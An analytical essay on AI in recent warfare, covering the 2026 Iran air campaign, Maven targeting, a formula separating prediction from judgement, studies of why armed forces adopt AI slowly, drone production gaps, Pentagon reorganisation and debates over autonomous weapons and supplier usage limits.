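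Later events support Albergotti's view of what the technology could do. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), again following Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, though it still cannot correct the official database. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. But the changes suggest that a useful check was feasible, and that the military had bought software for producing targets without insisting on equally good software for rejecting them. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

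### Did AI-aided air power fail?

Air forces have hoped for a century to win wars by bombing an enemy's homeland, and Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, thinks AI has only helped them repeat the attempt faster. His examples of earlier attempts include Korea, where the war ended in a draw even though American bombing had flattened cities, and Vietnam, where the United States lost despite dropping more bombs on the North than had fallen on Nazi Germany.

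Most of these campaigns failed without AI, so they are evidence against strategic bombing rather than against the software. Arquilla's best example is Afghanistan in 2001, because the aircraft stayed the same while their use changed. The Taliban held out through weeks of strategic bombing, then fell when American aircraft began supporting local fighters accompanied by special forces. He expects AI to matter most in that kind of close support, especially through autonomous drones, and also praises its use in maintenance and logistics.

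Just Security makes the best case on the other side. It judges the campaign tactically impressive because American forces quickly won control of the air and could then strike almost at will. In the opening phase they acted faster than Iran could respond, which is the advantage Cooper claimed for AI. But no follow-on operation was ready to exploit the disruption, and the war's aims kept shifting between Iran's missiles, its nuclear programme, its government and the Strait. On this view, speed worked as intended, and political leaders had no plan for using the result. Just Security also warns against judging air power in isolation in a war that included a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy.

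The two assessments conflict most clearly over Iraq in 2003. Just Security cites American air force doctrine that early strikes on Iraq's leaders and security infrastructure helped the coalition to attack the Republican Guard sooner. Arquilla says the bombing of cities and infrastructure did little for the ground forces, which were advancing well anyway. If the doctrine is right, fast targeting complements a ground campaign or another follow-on, and the Iran war shows only what such targeting achieves without one. If Arquilla is right, a follow-on in Iran would have made the strategic bombing only slightly more useful. The Iran war can't settle this, because the United States never combined the bombing with a follow-on.

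Just Security's explanation of the failure seems better overall, but it doesn't support the larger hopes for AI. Even with control of the air, the campaign neither brought down the government nor reopened the Strait. An air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, but his son, who is at least as hardline, succeeded him. The killing signalled that the government was fighting for survival, which gave it a reason to endure almost anything. Steckler, whose main subject was how armed forces adopt AI, also concluded that the software greatly increased the speed and scale of strikes but brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights.

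### Faster targeting and a different idea of war

The American plan rested on the old idea that an enemy who loses enough valuable things at once will collapse or give in. Just Security points out that the first night followed existing doctrine "to the letter", and uses the opening of the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate that doctrine. AI made each target easier to find and plan for, but did not change the reason for striking it.

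Iran could not defeat American aircraft, so it instead attacked bases, neighbouring countries and shipping. It needed only to maintain a credible threat to the Strait, which is very hard to eliminate by bombing. If Iran has 200 launchers and each independently has a 98 percent chance of being destroyed, four survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. A bombing campaign can therefore destroy nearly every target and still leave shipowners with good reason to stay away.

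Scharre argued in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that cheap drones helped Iran do this. By 8 April Iran had launched more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at countries in the region. Even at the higher estimate of $35,000 each, 4,400 drones cost about $154 million, the price of 38 or 39 Patriot interceptors at $4 million each. The United States used roughly half of its Patriot interceptors and between 50 and 80 percent of its interceptors for THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles. The newer Coyote interceptor costs much less, at about $125,000, but that is still several times the price of a drone.

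But Scharre's evidence is partly about missiles. Missiles destroyed a $300 million early-warning aircraft and struck five tanker aircraft, and THAAD was not built to stop drones. Iran's strategy also didn't depend on recent AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces Iran's interest in drones to the war with Iraq, when its first prototype appeared in 1985. Iran reportedly benefited from cheap AI, though, through satellite pictures. A Chinese company, MizarVision, published pictures of American forces, some of which AI had labelled, and Iran later attacked several of the sites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Iran must have known where the large bases were, but current pictures of aircraft and radars would have been useful, and it didn't have to build a satellite to get them.

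So the side with far better AI used it within an old idea of war, and its opponent, which had a different idea, relied mostly on cheap airframes and missiles. This supports Rogers's view that other changes matter at least as much as the machines. The distinction between old and new ideas of war is less clear in Gaza. Bombing militants was an old idea, but if the officers' account of Lavender is right, looser rules and easier identification together extended it to militants so junior that it became almost a different policy.

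### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay anticipated much of this in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which fill in missing information, such as whether a building is a barracks. A decision also needs data and judgement, and by judgement they mean deciding what outcomes are worth. Both complement prediction, so they become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expected AI to make people more important in war, and to bring friction and controversy rather than quick robotic victories.

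A simple formula separates the two parts. Let *p* be the probability that a target is military, *V* the value of destroying it if it is, and *L* the harm done if it is civilian. A strike does more good than harm on average only if *pV* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* > *L*/(*V* + *L*).

Software can estimate *p*, but somebody has to choose *V* and *L*. If *L* is nine times *V*, the strike needs *p* above 90 percent, and if *L* is 99 times *V*, it needs *p* above 99 percent. An army that attacks everyone on a list it believes to be 90 percent accurate is therefore acting as if wrongly killing a civilian were at most nine times as bad as killing a militant is useful, even before it counts the people nearby. (The law of war is stricter than this sum. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence in Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.)

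Officers can argue about *V* and *L* for each target when an army finds 50 a year, but at 100 a day they need a general rule, such as a limit on civilian deaths, and any mistake in the rule affects every strike. This is probably the clearest way that cheap prediction raises the value of judgement. The Minab strike similarly shows the value of good data, since an accurate record of one building would have saved more than 150 lives.

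The argument is weaker now that models do more than predict. When Maven ranks targets by importance, it already estimates *V*. A model can also learn from commanders' past decisions to predict what they would choose, which turns some of their judgement into prediction. Human judgement may then become less valuable in routine cases, contrary to what Goldfarb and Lindsay expected. Such a model will also copy the commanders' mistakes, including any belief that more strikes bring victory closer.

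The argument holds up better for the aims of a war. A model can learn to recognise missile launchers from thousands of labelled pictures, but there are few wars to learn from, and each is different. Generals have the same problem, so it isn't a reason to assume that they would judge better than a good model. The stronger reason is that *V* depends on what a government wants, and American leaders had not agreed on that in this war. A better model could have shown that their aims conflicted, or that further strikes were unlikely to reopen the Strait, but the leaders would still have had to choose between those aims unless they had given the model the authority to do so.

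There is little public evidence about whether anyone asked if more strikes would help win the war. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* paraphrases an unnamed diplomat who thought that AI had helped with operations but not strategy. The claim is plausible but second-hand. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with winning.

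## Studies of adoption: why armed forces change slowly

In Iran, American forces used some of the best AI available to do a familiar job faster. Research on adoption helps explain why armed forces can often buy a new technology long before they are ready to fight differently with it.

### Horowitz: money and disruption

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied his theory of adoption capacity to AI. According to the theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its financial cost and on how much it disrupts the organisation. The financial cost depends partly on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Disruption is greatest when an innovation changes what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of an elite, such as fighter pilots. These two factors correspond roughly to *p*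 and *c* in the invented example of complementarity.

Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was also the world's best at using battleships, and it first saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. Japan and the United States turned carriers into mobile airfields. Horowitz thinks leading forces often struggle in this way because it is hard to argue for disruptive change in an organisation that believes it is already ahead.

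He expected AI to spread quickly, with little lasting advantage to being first, if armed forces use much the same algorithms as businesses do. If the most important military uses need specialised research or enormous amounts of computing, he expected rich early adopters to keep a lead. He left both possibilities open in 2018.

The first now looks closer to right for language models. Scharre estimates that Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and he thinks AI spreads faster than armed forces can absorb it. When rivals can all buy similar models, *c* matters more than *p*.

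The theory also predicts that the same armed force will adopt different kinds of AI at different speeds. The Pentagon has given three million people access to language models, and over a million have used them, though some may have tried them only once. Drones met more resistance because they compete with pilots. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the US Army's aviation centre, argued against buying many more. "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms," he said, as quoted by Steckler.

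### Steckler's eight bottlenecks

Jake Steckler's August 2026 study for Carnegie examines what slows the American military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as its example. Steckler was an army aviation officer before he became a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance organisation. The study draws on documents, interviews and his own service. Its endnotes cite seven people, including a Ukrainian soldier, two serving American officers and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre.

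| Bottleneck | One of Steckler's examples | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection programs that fit on small devices do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The army kept pairing helicopters with an ageing drone that some units left at home | Gives way once the consequences are clear |
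| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator, a plan for thousands of drones, split one weapon between two offices and delivered only hundreds on time | Speeds up |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer said building drones in the US costs 100 times as much, because weapons can't use Chinese parts | Output rises, but some parts stay unavailable |
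| Testing | The navy's Fire Scout drone first flew in 2013 but got clearance for operations only in 2019 | Speeds up, down to a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | A warship captain delayed an AI update in 2024 because he was unsure about using it in combat | Remains very complex |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep their authority |

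The helicopter case is the most informative. In 2006 an American task force in Iraq paired Apache helicopters with drones and kept changing its equipment and methods. A.T. Ball, who commanded the aviation brigade involved, said that missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for either aircraft alone. From 2014 the army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an older drone that took longer to launch than an Apache and couldn't fly in weather as bad. The army treated the drone as an extra pair of eyes for the pilot and kept up the pairing until 2025. Steckler's squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing.

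Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, told Steckler that infantry units had considered the drone a "valued asset", while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". This is close to the comparison historians look for, of one technology in two organisations, but it is one man's account, and the two kinds of unit wanted the drone for different jobs.

A study of barriers will naturally collect failures, though Steckler includes a success, the LUCAS attack drone. Its maker, SpektreWorks, may have as few as 15 employees, but the drone was flying in combat less than a year after the company won a $30 million contract. Engineers had copied it from Iran's Shahed, which probably saved a lot of time. A more serious limit is that interviews can't measure how much delay each barrier causes. Removing seven of the eight barriers may achieve very little if a new system has to get past them all.

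### Would total war come too late?

Steckler argues that a total war with an equal opponent would reduce most of these barriers. He also warns that armed forces might then redesign their doctrine, units, training and supply too late.

Ukraine is the best evidence that war removes barriers to adoption. Its leaders at first resisted FPV and fibre-optic drones as too crude, then gave in to demand from the front. Officials cut the time for testing and approving a new drone from one or two years to as little as two weeks. The United States has also moved fast under pressure. Scharre reports that it fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about 18 months after Robert Gates, then defence secretary, made them a priority in 2007.

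But by 2007 the Iraq war was four years old, and Steckler writes that hundreds of people had died because of the delay. Some work is also slow even when people want it done quickly. Western governments agreed to give Ukraine F-16s in May 2023, the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. In the Second World War the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to the enemy.

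So Steckler's two claims are compatible, because war quickly makes people willing to change, but the change itself still takes time. The US Army needed 12 years to replace its fitness test. Even if a war made the Army work six times as fast, a similar change would still take two years, and a new way of fighting is much harder to introduce than a fitness test. Ukraine had time to adapt because its war has gone on for years, and it could buy Chinese parts throughout. An American war with China might be shorter and would probably cut off the supply of those parts at the start.

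### Four million drones against 50,000

Scharre contrasts the four million drones that Ukraine makes each year with the 50,000 that the US Army is acquiring. Both figures appear in a Reuters interview with the army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, which The Jerusalem Post carried in November 2025. Scharre may have relied on the same interview, so it only weakly confirms his figures. Steckler says that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, or about 3.3 million a year, which is a better check on the Ukrainian figure.

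The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets one service's purchases against a whole country's output, and the American figure is out of date. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme originally planned to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, with the price falling from $5,000 to $2,300 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. By June 2026 the programme was aiming for more than 200,000 by 2027, at a final price of about $3,000 each, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. Even the original plan came to only about 4 percent of Ukraine's annual output.

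Deliveries are smaller still. The Pentagon said in June that it had ordered 30,000 drones, but Breaking Defense found only 20,000 on the programme's website, partly because one winning company had no contract yet. In August, Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that a lack of parts was holding up deliveries. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more from the second-round winners.

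Official totals can also mislead. In November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of them were defences against drones and about 1,300 were attack drones.

Price explains part of the gap between the two countries. If a Ukrainian drone costs $500 and an American one $5,000, the same money buys ten times as many in Ukraine. But Ukraine's four million drones are 80 times America's 50,000, so at those prices Ukraine would also be spending eight times as much in total, about $2 billion a year against $250 million. These figures are rough because both forces buy many kinds of drone.

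American drones cost more because Chinese companies dominate the market for small drones and their parts, and rules restrict what the Pentagon can buy from them. American labour also costs more. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that it pays an average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a similar American earns. These causes have very little to do with the price of AI, so cheaper AI would hardly narrow the price gap.

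Scharre thinks the United States should be able to produce close to four million drones a year, since its economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's. It probably could, but an army at peace would be unwise to try. Ukraine uses up its drones within weeks, while an American stockpile would become outdated in storage. Driscoll's other aim, a supply chain that can expand quickly when a war starts, seems more sensible.

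### What the Pentagon has changed

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI office out of the senior leadership and into its research department. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, argued that this would signal to soldiers that AI was still an experiment, when the Pentagon's real problem was that successful pilot projects "refuse to scale". As an exception, they cite a command network that reached a basic working version in 18 months and global use six months later. They credit its developers with changing procedures along with the software. Plumb used to run the AI office, so she had reasons to defend its rank and record.

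The January 2026 AI strategy was much more ambitious. It requires the Pentagon to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, and it lets a Barrier Removal Board waive requirements that are not in law. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that by August the board existed and the Pentagon had raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. But the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its main AI projects, as well as deadlines to set up three bodies that Congress had authorised, including one to evaluate AI and another to oversee it.

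Kane and Chaudhry argue that the board can waive a rule but can't supply the engineers, computers and data needed to test new models. The Pentagon also cut its main testing office in May 2025, by roughly half by their account and nearly three-quarters by Steckler's. Kane and Chaudhry expect poor testing to slow adoption, because soldiers avoid tools they don't trust. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but Steckler's warship captain behaved as this argument predicts.

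Drones have prompted a larger reorganisation, though most of it is still a plan. In July the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. That office has already delivered equipment. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the services' drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Each service would also form its own component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

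Vincent (2026) obtained the Pentagon's timetable for the new command and published it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The organisers planned to give the services directions on robotics careers by 4 December and to choose a commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating such a command requires a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

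Robotics careers may prove the most important item, because they would give officers a reason to specialise in drones. Hegseth named the project Agincourt, after the English longbowmen's victory in 1415, though Vincent points out that France won the Hundred Years' War.

### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers describe modernisation in three overlapping stages. Mechanisation brought engines and armour, "informatization" added networks and precision weapons, and "intelligentization" is supposed to spread AI through weapons, logistics and command. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". The Communist Party's 2022 congress report called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

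Those statements set a direction, and the clearest organisational change came in April 2024, when China abolished its Strategic Support Force and gave space, cyber operations and information networks to separate forces. Better control of networks should help an army that wants to use AI everywhere, but China may have had other reasons for the change. Steckler also cites reports that Chinese soldiers are training for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. If those reports are right, China is already adapting its training to American AI as well as its own.

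Observers can easily overrate China if they compare its doctrine with American practice. The Pentagon also promises an "AI-first" force in its documents, but reporters and auditors reveal the deadlines it misses. Outsiders see far fewer of China's failures. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its new doctrine has not been tested in one.

### Must a human pull the trigger?

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Steckler calls it deliberately loose. An officer who sends a weapon into an area to attack any radar it finds has arguably exercised judgement, even though the machine picks the target. The White House told the Pentagon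 to update the directive by September 2026.

International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The same month, Voice of America reported the US treasury secretary as saying that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching a system on.

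The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier can set a stricter rule. Anthropic wanted to keep the right to limit the use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and brought in other suppliers. A presidential memorandum of 5 June then ordered the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. According to Steckler, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the safeguards Anthropic had demanded, and some of their staff resigned.

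A good argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight. Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this argument, but think the Pentagon weakens its case by lacking the capacity to check what the models do. The dispute also shows that a company has little power to enforce a limit when competitors will sell a similar product without one, so the commercial competition that spreads AI quickly also erodes such limits.

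Rogers's prediction that humans would still pull the trigger has held up better in practice than in policy. Drones in Ukraine still need at least one pilot, and American officers approve strikes, partly because the machines are unreliable. Better machines would remove that reason. The prediction was too simple even in 2001, because the US Navy's Phalanx gun had been able to detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself since 1980. In 2003, Patriot batteries running largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry cite a later inquiry which found that the operators had no way to question the system's output.

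### Kreps: from laboratory to combat in months

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks armed forces are adopting AI without the long delays that held back earlier technologies. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) notes that laser-guided bombs worked in Vietnam years before they became central to American operations. Maven, by contrast, went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. Ukraine's Delta, which combines reports from drones, satellites and other sensors, received updates within days while units were fighting. Soldiers also adopt commercial tools on their own initiative. In one Pacific exercise, an American soldier paired a reconnaissance drone with an FPV drone to improve targeting, without orders or training to do so.

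Kreps and Steckler disagree less than it seems, because Kreps mostly measures how long it takes for someone to use a tool in the field, while Steckler asks when a whole force will fight differently. Maven was adopted quickly by her measure, but nine years after work on it began, Steckler found that the American way of fighting had not changed. Navies had likewise started using radio quickly but taken longer to change how they fought.

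Kreps's evidence does weaken the idea that armed forces are slow at everything. Software needs no new factory, and a soldier can try it the same day. Wales's expectation that cheap intelligence would spread widely looks right for this kind of use. But Kreps also warns that adoption is moving faster than doctrine, training and oversight. NATO members, for example, apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems' outputs, so two allies may see the same data and only one may fire. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient, but in September 2024 the government banned Telegram on official devices for fear that Russia could use it to track them.

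Kreps relies on public cases, which probably favour tools that worked well enough to announce. Steckler's interviews have the opposite bias, since people remember the programmes that frustrated them. Official documents record what leaders intended, and classified results are missing from all these studies. Kreps proposes that commanders use exercises to give several units identical AI outputs and compare what the units do, which would produce better data. If some of those units had also trained under new procedures, the comparison would show how much the procedures added.
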